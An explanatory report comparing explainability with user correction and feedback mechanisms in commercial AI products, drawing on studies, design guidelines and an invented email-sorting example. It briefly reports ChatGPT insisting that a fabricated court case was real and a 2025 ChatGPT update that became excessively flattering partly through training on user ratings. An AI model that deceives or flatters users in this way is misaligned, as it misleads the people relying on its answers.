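# Explainability and user feedback as ways to correct AI models in commercial products

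## The difference between explaining a model and correcting it

Commercial software increasingly contains machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from example data rather than following rules written by a programmer. Banks use them to score loan applications, software companies to suggest code, and customer-service departments to sort mail and draft replies. All of these models get some cases wrong. Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making them understandable to people. Work on feedback and control deals with the buttons, edits, forms and settings through which people change what a system produces.

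Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, describe explanation as a chain in which a method supplies information, the information improves a person's understanding, and that understanding helps the person get what they wanted, such as a fairer or more usable system. Explanation leaves the system itself unchanged unless somebody then acts on it. A correction is an action by a person that replaces a wrong output or changes how the system will behave later.

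Researchers have long discussed explaining and correcting models together. In August 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA briefed prospective bidders on its new XAI programme. The briefing slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed six questions a user might have, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?" A second list described what the user would think once the research had succeeded. It paired the question about correcting an error with "I know why you erred", which covers the cause of the error but not how to correct it. Gunning did include showing users how to correct mistakes among the programme's aims, but added "(perhaps)" after it and marked correctability as "Extra Credit" in the evaluation plan. The slides show only the programme's initial priorities, not what the research teams later built.

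### Three questions about a wrong output

Someone who distrusts an output may want to know whether it is wrong, why it is wrong, or how to stop it happening again.

Judging whether a model is wrong mostly means comparing its output with the world. A clerk who reads a misfiled email knows where it belongs without knowing anything about the model that filed it. An explanation can help when the output is harder to judge, though the useful explanation is often about the output rather than the model. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives the example of a product that writes spreadsheet formulas from plain-language requests. The user needs to know what the formula does and how it works. An explanation of the language model that wrote it would matter far less and might confuse the user.

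The cause of a model's error may well lie outside the model, in a missing document, a badly worded instruction or an out-of-date price list. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, wanted to see what an AI system had relied on so that they could check whether it had the same information they had. Although they could not debug the algorithm, they could in principle correct errors in its input.

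A user who knows why a model made an error may still have no way to prevent it from happening again. An office worker, for example, may see that a filter reacts to the word "invoice" but be unable to change that. Users can also correct an error without knowing its cause. Microsoft's *Focused Inbox for Outlook* describes two ways to do this. A user can right-click an unimportant message and move it to a secondary tab, which affects only that message, or choose "Always move to Other inbox" from the same menu, which redirects all future mail from the sender.

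Quality managers distinguish between fixing a fault and fixing its cause. *MDSAP QMS P0009* (2024), a fault-handling procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration publishes for an international programme of medical-device audits, takes its definitions from the ISO 9000 standard. It defines a "correction" as eliminating a detected fault and a "corrective action" as eliminating the cause to prevent recurrence. In AI products, "correction" commonly covers both, which causes much confusion about what a feedback button does. The procedure also requires staff to establish the cause before they take corrective action. This requirement is looser in machine learning, because a developer can retrain a model on corrected examples and see an error disappear without anyone having identified its cause. Only testing will then show how far the repair extends.

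### Explanation, transparency, internals and feedback

An explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. An example is the line "because you watched" above a row of films on a streaming service. *Talking Back*, by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, uses the standard terms "local explanation" for one that covers a single decision and those close to it, and "global explanation" for one that covers the whole model.

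A faithful explanation matches what actually caused the output. Plausible explanations are easier to get, particularly from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Sarkar argues that a chatbot cannot report how it produced an answer, because it has no access to the weights or computations involved. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and generates more text word by word, just as it generated the answer. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had invented was real. ChatGPT replied that it was and that it could be found in legal databases. The argument needs some adjustment for newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since that text does feed into the answer. However, a reader still cannot tell from the text alone whether it omits something that mattered.

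Transparency is broader than explanation. It means disclosing information about a system, including its data, limits and use, whether or not anyone explains individual outputs. Liao and Vaughan (2023) note in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that researchers have no agreed definition of transparency, and stress that its purpose is to give each audience an appropriate understanding. One product example is the system card, a document in which a chatbot's provider describes the system's tests, limitations and known risks. In a survey by Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), reported in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, 73% of the 94 people who build AI products knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 29% of the 250 end users.

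Model internals are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the computations a model performs with them. In a simple spam filter, one weight might tie the word "prize" to junk mail. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights. Publishing a model's internals is a form of transparency, but an office clerk could not learn from them how the model works. Liao and Vaughan separate a functional understanding of what a system can do from a mechanistic understanding of how it works. Knowing which kinds of cases a product gets wrong is functional understanding, and it may be enough for someone trying to get better results from the product.

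Feedback can be explicit or implicit. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* defines explicit feedback as information a user intentionally provides to improve the system, such as a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer. Implicit feedback is a signal the product's makers infer from behaviour. Outlook's sorting, for example, takes account of the contacts a user interacts with. Implicit signals are plentiful but ambiguous. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google's design guidebook for AI products, warns that a person may open an item out of passing curiosity or in order to dismiss it. Most explicit signals give little information. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked one output, but it doesn't identify what was wrong or supply a better output. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, complained that spam filters let people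 "scold" the algorithm but gave them no way to tell it why it was wrong. Letting users give feedback about which parts of the input should matter is one answer to that complaint.

### Who can change what

Langer and colleagues sort the people with a stake in an AI system into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Regulators set rules from outside, and the other four correspond to the parties in a commercial product. The provider builds or supplies the system. The business customer is the organisation that buys it and uses it in its own work. The end user works with the outputs, and the affected person is someone the system helps make a decision about, such as a loan applicant. One person can have several of these roles. For example, a freelance translator with a chatbot subscription is both business customer and end user.

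The provider can make the broadest changes. It can alter training data, retrain the model, rewrite the rules that apply to everyone and ship the result to all customers. But many providers build on another company's model. Liao and Vaughan point out that whoever adapts a language model often did not create it and may only be able to send it requests over a network, without access to its weights.

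A business customer typically controls the model's standing instructions, the documents the product consults, and the tasks staff may use it for. Some customers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. The provider limits what customers can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes the document that governs how the company's models should behave, distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults. A customer who thinks a refusal is a mistake can therefore correct it if it comes from a default, but can only ask OpenAI to change the rule if it comes from a hard rule.

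End users can replace an output, reword a request, add missing information, adjust personal settings, or override the system in a particular case. Affected people usually have no controls. They can dispute the facts or ask for a human review if the company or the law gives them a way.

The person best placed to spot an error often can't fix its source. Kulesza and colleagues wrote about programs that learn from a single person, such as a personal spam filter. They argued that only this person could judge whether the program was right, since no specialist could fix every user's filter. When thousands of companies share a model, the user still sees the mistake first but can't change the model's weights, which are held elsewhere.

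### An invented example: sorting customer email

Suppose a retailer buys a service that sorts customer emails into queues such as billing, returns and cancellations. In this invented example, the service handles 10,000 emails a month at 95% accuracy, so 500 go to the wrong queue. A clerk takes two minutes to read and move each one, which adds up to about 17 hours a month. If the service doesn't learn from these moves, the clerk will have another 500 to move next month.

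Now suppose that 300 of the 500 share one cause. Customers who want to cancel an order tend to reply to the confirmation email. The quoted confirmation contains the word "invoice", so the sorter sends the message to billing. A single change, sorting only on the new text, removes all 300.

| | Errors a month | Accuracy | Clerk's time a month | Clerk's time a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixes only | 500 | 95% | 16 h 40 min | 200 h |
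| Shared cause removed | 200 | 98% | 6 h 40 min | 80 h |

Any repair that takes the retailer less than ten hours of work saves more time than that in the first month. Single fixes can't save this time, however diligently the retailer makes them, because each one deals with an email that has already arrived.

An explanation could help the clerk find the cause that the errors share. The clerk can see that a message is in the wrong queue, but not why. If the product highlights the words that most influenced the sorting, the clerk sees "invoice" highlighted in the quoted text, and by the fifth such email suspects that the word is causing the errors. Kulesza and colleagues built something similar into AutoCoder, a prototype that labelled passages of interview transcripts. It displayed the features that most influenced each label and, beside each rule, a count of the passages the rule could affect,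 including those it labelled correctly. If "invoice" also sends 900 genuine billing emails to the correct queue, deleting the rule would fix 300 errors but might cause up to 900. Ignoring quoted text is safer, but the clerk can only choose that repair after seeing where in the message the word occurs.

The retailer has other ways to find or fix the problem. A supervisor with no information about the model could list the clerk's 500 moves, notice that 300 were from billing to cancellations, read twenty of those messages and spot the quoted confirmations. Or the provider could retrain the sorter on the moves and hope that it picks up the pattern. An explanation has to be faster or more precise than these methods. It also has to be faithful, since a plausible but false account would lead the retailer to repair the wrong thing. If the 500 errors had had 500 unrelated causes, explaining each one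 would have saved almost no work.

The calculation also leaves out the time needed to find the errors. If someone had to skim all 10,000 emails at ten seconds each, that would take nearly 28 hours a month, more than the repairs.

### The five steps of a correction

A lasting correction takes five steps: someone notices the error, someone records it, the record reaches a person or program that can act on it, the system changes, and someone checks the change. The FDA's audit procedure is similar. Any staff member can report a problem, the report goes into a log, a named person is responsible for it, and someone tests whether the fix worked. An AI product can lose a correction at any of the five steps.

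In the retailer's case, a billing clerk notices the error when opening a message about a cancellation. Moving the message to the right queue creates a record only if the product logs such moves. If recording depends on a feedback button, users may not realise they can give feedback, or might not be able to tell which output it refers to, according to Microsoft's guidance.

The record of the clerk's moves then has to reach the provider. Google PAIR describes two routes for explicit feedback. A product team can read it for themes and change the product, or it can go directly into the model as a signal. Free-text comments may suit only the first route, and Microsoft advises companies to set up a process for interpreting them. If the record stays in the retailer's mail system, the provider will not learn of the moves by either route.

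User feedback may change a model late or not at all. According to Google PAIR, engineers may hold back a model update until they have more data or a new version is due, and some "show less of this" buttons only filter what appears on the screen without changing the model. A user who expects the model to learn from the button will see the same error again and conclude, with some justification, that the feedback was ignored.

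Checking is the easiest step to skip because the original complaint has gone away by then. The FDA's procedure has staff ask whether the action covers all the affected work and whether it has introduced new faults. Since 2024, someone other than the person who made the repair has had to do the final check. The question about new faults is especially important for AI products. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI said one contributing cause was a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The email sorter's provider can easily check a correction by running the old and new versions on a few thousand emails whose correct queue is already known, then counting both the errors that have appeared and those that have gone.

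## What business customers and users ask for

The claim that business customers would rather correct an AI product's outputs than understand its internals rests mostly on indirect evidence. Researchers have asked engineers, birdwatchers, defence professionals and marketing staff about explanations, and executives about what they want from AI vendors. None of these studies reports giving business buyers a choice between a way to correct the product and an explanation of how it works. Several support part of the claim, and some of their findings count against it.

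### Buyers of AI products

The closest thing to direct evidence is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at MIT. It draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, all carried out between January and June 2025. It reports that 66% of executives wanted systems that learn from feedback, and 63% wanted systems that retain context, so that staff don't have to explain the same background each time. One buyer said a tool was useful for a week, but then it "just repeats the same mistakes".

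The researchers also sorted the interviews by what executives looked for in a vendor, and listed six things: a vendor they trust, an understanding of their workflow, little disruption to existing tools, clear limits on the use of data, the ability to improve over time, and flexibility when their processes change. The list doesn't include explainability, which supports the claim only weakly, since executives may not have been asked about explanations or may have thought of them as part of trusting the vendor. The researchers also name "opaque decision support" among the kinds of product that tended to stall, although they attribute the trouble to how much these tools have to be tailored to each company.

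There are other reasons for caution. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends agents with memory as the solution to the problem it describes. The report describes ChatGPT's memory feature as a beta at the time of the interviews, so some of the complaints about products' lack of memory may be out of date. Challapally and colleagues describe their figures on how many projects succeed as only "directionally accurate".

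One of their interviewees, a corporate lawyer, kept using ChatGPT for drafting even though her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool. With ChatGPT she could "guide the conversation and iterate" until she had what she needed. She also thought its answers were better, so her choice doesn't show how much the ability to correct them mattered. For sensitive contracts, she wanted a system that also learned from her earlier edits.

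The US government is an unusually powerful buyer. In December 2025 its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo on how federal agencies should buy large language models. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists what agencies must request from vendors at a minimum: an acceptable-use policy, system cards or similar documents, guides for end users, and a way for end users to give feedback, such as an email inbox. OMB also told agencies not to require vendors to disclose model weights, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

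This buyer asks for transparency and a feedback channel but nothing about the model's internals, much as the claim would predict. However, the memo implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI, and the feedback channel is meant for staff to report outputs that violate the order's principles. An agency concerned with whether a model sorts its email correctly might ask for something else.

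### Who uses explanations, and for what

Companies that can explain their models have mostly kept the explanations in-house. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with two groups. The first was about 20 data scientists in technology and financial services whose teams did not use explanation tools. The second was about 30 people at roughly 20 organisations, half of them commercial, who were asked how their organisations used explanations. The most common use was by machine-learning engineers, to check and debug a model before release. The most common type of explanation was feature importance, which scores how much each input, such as an applicant's income, contributed to a prediction. In five of the eight working systems the paper summarises, the explanations went to engineers, and in the other three they went to loan officers,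 insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

The interviewees gave reasons other than lack of demand for not showing explanations to end users. Explanations often clashed with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern. Some took too long to compute while a user waited, and others risked exposing private data. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* similarly argues that organisations put engineering priorities first and that explainability has largely failed users and affected communities. Because the interviewees described problems with supplying explanations, the interviews can't measure how much customers want them. They do show that the people who used explanations most were those who could change the model.

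Customers who ask for "explainable AI" may want to use it to correct the model. In *What Do People Really Want When They Say They Want "Explainable AI?"*, Brennen (2020) drew on 40 interviews and two focus groups held over nine months. Brennen found that people in the field used terminology inconsistently and wanted explainability for different purposes, including debugging models, understanding bias and building trust. Vendors would therefore benefit from asking customers how they plan to use the explanation.

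For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, including former military staff and government scientists. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had, though the researchers had expected everyone to want explanations. One said, "I don't care much about the details of the algorithms." More of them asked what data the system had learned from, whether that data was biased, and whether it matched the case in hand. They also wanted to know how the system fails, and to be able to talk to its engineers or to a vendor they trusted. The researchers turned the results into a "Stakeholder Playbook", a guide to what people in different roles need to know.

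Eleven of the 18 professionals interviewed said that they or others sometimes need to dig into the technical details, and several said emphatically that more knowledge would have helped them in the past. The same person could be indifferent to these details in one role and curious about them in another. The interviews can't show whether these professionals would rather have corrected the systems, because the seven planned questions were all about using and understanding AI.

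*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) shows that what users seem to want depends heavily on how researchers ask. The researchers interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, for about an hour each. They chose people who ranged from novice to expert in both birds and AI. For every question on a list about the app's AI, most participants either felt they knew the answer or were curious to know more. The interviewers then asked how much effort they would make to find out. Ten of the 20 would not make much, including one who said, "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way." With the list alone, the researchers would have reported a strong demand for technical detail.

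All 20 users wanted information that would help them get better identifications. They mentioned the app's strengths and weaknesses, its confidence in each answer, and when in a recording it had detected a particular species. Liao and Vaughan call this kind of knowledge functional. But Merlin's users are hobbyists, and misidentifying a bird does them little harm. A company that relies on a model to set insurance premiums has more reason to examine its inner workings, or to pay someone who can.

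For a 2023 Microsoft study, *Surfacing AI Explainability in Enterprise Product Visual Design*, Tandon and Wang tested a dashboard that predicts which customers are likely to leave. Fifteen marketers, business analysts and data specialists imagined that they worked for a food-subscription company and had to decide which customers should receive coupons. The dashboard gave the model a letter grade for performance, grouped customers by risk and ranked the factors that most influenced the predictions. Five participants were too confused to recommend anything. Three chose the largest group of customers, although two other groups were more likely to leave.

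The researchers then worked with designers and data experts on two new versions, with clearer labels, an accuracy score out of 100 and plain-language notes that appeared when the user pointed at a chart. Of 18 new participants, 16 made a recommendation, and the less technical ones did about as well as the others. This suggests that explanations are useful to business users, although most of the additions explained the charts and the model's accuracy rather than its computations. The ranking of factors does explain the model's behaviour, and it had been the easiest chart to understand from the start. Six of the first 15 participants based their recommendation at least partly on it.

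The study can't show which of the changes helped, because the designers made several at once and tested them on different people. Participants also had no way to correct the model, so the study provides little evidence about whether business users would choose explanations or a way to make corrections. Understanding a chart better did not make people more sceptical. In the first round, four participants took the green circle around the "A" to mean that the model made no errors, and in the second, everyone trusted the data.

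### Reasons for preferring correction

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Respondents preferred sample product messages that reminded them to check results or invited feedback over general warnings that AI makes mistakes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI outputs at least sometimes. One did so because "I am responsible for the results", and another did not want to send a client something wrong. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, such as a web search, which requires no knowledge of the model.

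These consumers were describing their own habits, and people may check less than they say. A far larger set of interviews points the same way but has a similar weakness. In December 2025, Anthropic had its chatbot Claude interview 80,508 Claude users who had accepted an open invitation. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that their most common worry was unreliability, at 26.7%, in a category that included the burden of checking. But someone who worries about unreliability may just want a more accurate product, without particularly wanting to correct or understand it.

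People may also need explanations because they are responsible for a tool's answers. One professional interviewed by Hoffman and colleagues described having to tell a commander, "I do not really know how this answer came out." To avoid that, they would change the tool's inputs to see what happened, or repeat the analysis by hand and compare the results. Explanations matter less for tasks like drafting a polite email, because nobody asks how it was done. When a superior or customer is likely to ask why, users need an explanation as well as a correct answer.

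Most customers know their own work but not machine learning. This is another argument against explanations, but it applies more to technical ones. Merlin's users complained that a sample explanation listing features such as "long beak" and "white body" was too general, and suggested birders' terms such as "rump" and "wingbars". Fourteen of the 20 users preferred explanations that matched parts of their photo to parts of birds in other photos, which is close to how birders teach each other. Only a few had no interest in explanations, including one who wanted the app to remain a black box so as not to "ruin the mystique". A large company may also employ people who know machine learning. The data specialists in the Microsoft study understood that a high grade didn't mean a perfect model.

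Most customers also can't change the model. Even a federal agency may find this difficult. According to OMB's memo, when an agency buys a language model through another company, any direct change to the product depends on whether the original developer will cooperate. Knowledge of the weights is therefore useless to most customers. They can still change how they use the product, but to do that they need to know when it fails. One Merlin user had worked out that the app did better with birds in profile, and raised the brightness or contrast of poor photos before uploading them. A business can use similar knowledge to decide whether to buy a product and which one to choose.

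The most persuasive reason is that people have little use for an explanation they can't act on, which also explains why engineers, who can act on explanations, use them most. Kim and colleagues showed Merlin's users heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photo that most influenced the identification. One user found heatmaps interesting but couldn't see how they would change anyone's use of the app, and asked, "Does it make you take a different photo?" Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) brought academics, lawyers, policymakers and people from industry together for a day to discuss explainability. One need they identified, according to Hoffman and colleagues' summary, was for explanations to match the actions people might take.

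Users want explanations for more than fixing the model. Fourteen users of Merlin, a bird identification app, wanted explanations so they could learn to identify birds without the app. Three who had worked with AI wanted to correct the app through the explanations themselves. One imagined tapping a highlighted patch of tree to tell the app that it was "not a part of the bird".

People who share a task with an AI system may need explanations to continue the work. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), participants solved problems together with a system that made some of the moves. When asked what they disliked about it, five said its reasoning was hard to follow. One wanted a commentary so that "you can pick up where it left off", and another suspected the system of making bad moves on purpose. An office worker who takes over a half-finished spreadsheet from an AI agent is in a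 similar position.

In one experiment, users wanted to be able to give feedback regardless of the model's quality, which suggests that people value having a say as well as having the model corrected.

### When buyers need an explanation

Some buyers have to give reasons for individual decisions. One data scientist who spoke to Bhatt and colleagues worked for a company that felt it had to "show your work" when it told customers about underwriting decisions (who gets a loan or insurance policy, and on what terms). Another company needed explanations to answer complaints. Financial firms also had to put every model through an internal audit by their risk and legal teams, and overturning one refusal would not show an auditor whether the model was sound. The firms wanted to change an input slightly and see how far the output moved, because an unexpectedly large jump can mean the model is unstable.

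Other errors go uncorrected because nobody can see them. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question about checking said they checked when a result looked suspicious. The researchers point out that this habit misses any error that looks plausible. With predictions, there may be no visible error to correct. Microsoft's redesigned dashboard included a note that 24,000 customers had a 15–18% risk of leaving. If that is right, between 3,600 and 4,320 of them will leave. But a single customer leaving or staying doesn't show that their score was wrong, so a marketer has no correction to enter.

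Errors of this kind show up only when someone compares the predictions with what happened to the whole group, which may take months. A list of influential factors could reveal a problem sooner. If the model gave great weight to a discount that the company had since withdrawn, a marketer would recognise the mistake immediately, without knowing how the model computes its scores. Engineers at the organisations Bhatt and colleagues studied used explanations in a similar way, comparing them with their own or experts' expectations to find patterns the model should not have learned.

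An error that recurs across thousands of cases also needs diagnosis, though not necessarily by the customer. The executives who complained to Challapally and colleagues about repeated mistakes wanted the mistakes to stop, and someone may have to find the cause first. Most of the data scientists in the study by Bhatt and colleagues struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs and which kinds of input it handled worst. Some hoped explanations would "narrow down where things are broken". So the provider may need an explanation tool even when the customer asks only for a lasting fix.

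A product that learns directly from its users' corrections could remove some of that work if the corrections are right. One Merlin user warned that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification could lead people to "double down" on it. If the app then learned from those users' confirmations, it would become more likely to repeat the mistake.

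## How products collect corrections and where the corrections go

Most generative AI products collect feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to the output. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products and found that eight had no feedback mechanism. The other 32 included chatbots such as ChatGPT, shopping assistants such as Amazon's Rufus, and AI features inside Reddit and WhatsApp. The researchers then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to each rate the feedback tools of three products. They also watched 13 eBay users try a clickable prototype of a new feedback form while imagining that an eBay AI feature had gone wrong.

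eBay funded the work, employs two of the four researchers and reviewed the manuscript, although the outside researchers ran the user tests. The inspection left out products that had no free version or required a business account. It therefore describes consumer software better than the tools companies buy.

### What feedback forms capture

Users who had to report an unhelpful answer readily chose the thumbs icons, and everyone noticed them when they were below the output. But some users with a more serious problem, such as harmful content, didn't use the thumbs because they saw them as just a vote. They searched the menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself. Telling the chatbot affects only that user unless the product passes the complaint on. The alternatives to thumbs did worse. One user found that five stars offered "too many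 shades of gray", and people were unsure how a flag beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down.

Votes are also hard to interpret because users disagree about what they are voting on. Even when a feature produced a single item, some participants thought the thumbs referred to that item and others thought they referred to the whole feature. Interpretations varied more when a feature returned both written advice and product listings. A thumbs-down could then mean poor advice, poor listings or a dislike of the assistant in general. The eBay experts doubted that separate thumbs for each part would help, since users might mix them up and would have more to do. Frik and colleagues still suggest testing separate, labelled thumbs for complex features.

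After a user clicks a thumb icon, many forms show a list of preset categories and a comment box. Most participants liked the presets. Several thought a company was more likely to act if they picked a category, to help staff sort the complaints, and then explained the details in their own words. However, some existing products used poorly worded categories, such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", and the experts found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate".

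The lists of feedback categories always covered quality, such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered bias, harm or offensive content. Some products hid those options a level down. If they are missing, users may not realise that the company wants to hear about such problems. Some participants couldn't see how the category "Stereotyping or bias" applied to eBay, and those who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". The researchers therefore recommend a combined category, "Offensive or biased". This makes the form easier to fill in, but a company that has to monitor bias can no longer count reports of it separately.

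A feedback form attached to single outputs will miss much bias. A manager who reads one AI-written job reference can't see that the tool tends to describe women as helpful and men as brilliant, because the pattern only shows when someone compares many references.

In most of the products, users couldn't tell whether their feedback would train the model for everyone or only adjust their own recommendations, who would read it, or what other data would be sent with it. When there was a notice, it sometimes appeared only after users had voted. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library*, a collection of 18 guidelines for AI products, recommends telling users the consequences of an action before and after they take it.

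### Editing an output and rating it

Microsoft has separate guidelines for correcting outputs and giving feedback. In its guideline on efficient correction, it asks designers to let users edit or refine a wrong output and to make clear that the system will learn from the change. Microsoft's *Encourage granular feedback* (2021) covers ratings and similar signals that users give during normal use. It offers four methods: inviting feedback on any output, requesting it on selected outputs, letting users report inappropriate content, and using existing public ratings or behaviour.

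Microsoft intends the two guidelines to work together, but users benefit immediately only from editing a draft, not from rating it. Editing improves their draft, whatever the company does with the edit. Frik and colleagues point out that a message like "your feedback will help improve the model" mainly describes a benefit to the company. An edit also gives the company more information than a rating, because it contains both the rejected wording and the preferred one.

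The design of a feedback form determines how much a provider can learn from each judgement. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that AI researchers too often treat this design as an implementation detail. One of Shi's examples is InstructGPT, the model behind the original ChatGPT, whose annotators ranked up to nine answers to the same request. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer produces none. Office workers won't rank nine drafts of an email, so a commercial product has to learn from less feedback. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on particular components of a system improved it more than feedback on its overall output, and a combination of several kinds of feedback worked best.

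Microsoft also warns that correcting a system repeatedly can take users more work than doing the task themselves. Suppose a clerk needs four minutes to write a reply, one minute to check an AI draft, and five more to repair a bad one. If a fraction *p* of the drafts is bad, using the AI takes 1 + 5*p* minutes on average, so it saves time only if fewer than 60% of drafts are bad. If checking takes three minutes, the limit falls to 20%. When a feature needs frequent correction, Microsoft advises designers to consider disabling it or letting users do so.

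### Who votes

Users who vote may differ from those who don't. For example, a hypothetical product might have 9,000 satisfied users and 1,000 dissatisfied ones. If 1% of the satisfied users vote thumbs-up and 5% of the dissatisfied users vote thumbs-down, there will be 90 positive votes and 50 negative ones. About 36% of the votes will be negative, although only 10% of users are dissatisfied. The other 950 dissatisfied users will have given no feedback through voting.

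The feedback form can add to this bias. Frik and colleagues found that products almost always collected negative feedback but collected positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some products accepted both kinds on the web but only negative feedback on mobile phones, so all feedback from phones would be complaints however well the product worked.

A company could correct the figure if it knew how much more often unhappy users vote. In the example they vote five times as often, so dividing the 50 negative votes by five gives 10 negative to 90 positive, the true proportion. The company can't work out the difference in voting rates from the votes alone, but it can estimate it by asking a random sample of users whether they are happy, a version of Microsoft's suggestion to request feedback on selected outputs. If 400 users all answered and 10% were unhappy, the margin of error would be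 about three percentage points. In practice some users will decline to answer, which brings back part of the bias.

Changes over time are easier to interpret, but only if people's voting habits stay the same. If the company halves the number of unhappy users to 500, the negative share of votes falls from 36% to 21%. If it instead leaves the model alone and makes the thumbs-up button more prominent, so that 2% of satisfied users vote, the negative share falls to 22%. A manager could hardly tell the two cases apart from the chart. The same bias can affect the model if the provider uses the votes for reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards outputs that earn better reactions.

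### Six routes for a correction

Once a user has made a correction, it can take one or more of six routes. The table compares them for typical products.

| Route | How fast it acts | What it affects | Who controls it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edit | At once | One output | End user | Reverse the edit |
| Saved instruction or memory | From the next request | One user, a team or a whole company | End user or business customer | Delete or reword it |
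| Added reference example | Once the system stores it | Cases that resemble the example | Whoever can edit the store | Remove it or restore an earlier copy |
| Human review queue | Before the output takes effect, after a wait | The cases in the queue | Business customer | Reopen the case |
| Periodic retraining | Often weeks or months | Everyone who uses that model | Whoever trains the model | Return to an earlier version |
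| Report to the provider | No fixed time, and perhaps never | Whatever the provider decides to change | Provider | Often impossible after sending |

Moving one cancellation email out of billing in the retailer's email sorter corrects only that email. The sorter will still send the next cancellation to billing, because it reacts to the word "invoice" in the quoted order confirmation.

If the sorter uses a language model, the retailer can add a standing instruction, such as "ignore quoted text when choosing a queue", which the model receives with every email. The model may not follow it every time, but the retailer can see the result the same day without waiting for the provider. A carelessly worded instruction does more damage than a careless edit. For example, "Send all replies to order confirmations to cancellations" would fix 300 errors but misfile every reply that asks about the bill.

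Where someone saves an instruction matters as much as its wording. If the clerk saves it as a personal preference, colleagues will continue to see the old error. If a supervisor saves it for the whole company, it will affect people who don't know it exists. Someone has to find the instruction before they can undo it, which is harder when a chatbot has created the memory automatically. A ChatGPT user who gets an odd answer can check for this by repeating the request in Temporary Chat and seeing whether the oddity goes away. Chats in that mode neither use nor create memories, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

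### Correcting a model by adding examples

A sorter can also compare each new email with stored emails whose correct queue someone has confirmed, and copy the queue of the most similar ones. Adding the misfiled cancellation to the store, with its correct queue, changes how the sorter treats similar emails without retraining it. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) tested this approach on factory inspection, where software looks for defects in photos of products.

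They started from an existing detector called PatchCore. It divides each photo into 784 patches and uses a ready-made image-recognition network to turn each patch into a list of numbers. A "memory bank" stores the lists from photos of good products. For every patch in a new photo, their version calculates the average distance to the nine most similar entries in the bank. The patch with the largest average distance determines the photo's score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a defect. The network's weights never change, so all of the detector's information about a particular product is in the bank.

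When an engineer marks a false alarm as normal, the program adds patches from that photo to the bank and no longer treats similar patches as unusual. The researchers recommend a version that adds only patches that differ enough from those already in the bank. For a missed defect, the program deletes the five patches in the bank that are closest to the photo's most isolated patch.

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on 15 kinds of object and surface, from toothbrushes to leather. They made corrections on 70% of the test photos and measured the results on the other 30%, repeating this with 20 different splits. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen defective item a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

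The method worked best when the detector started with few photos. With banks built from ten photos of good products, corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none. For metal nuts, the score rose from 0.677 to 0.927, compared with 0.900 for an uncorrected detector that used all 220 training photos. In categories where the ten-photo detector scored meaningfully below the full one, corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap.

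Detectors with full banks gained less. Four categories improved significantly, but four others became significantly worse when the program added every patch. When it added only unfamiliar patches, only one of those four, a grid pattern, was still significantly worse. In every category that became worse, the score on the photos available for correction still rose, because the bank now held copies of patches from the corrected photos. An engineer who looked only at the photos available for correction would have thought the corrections were working.

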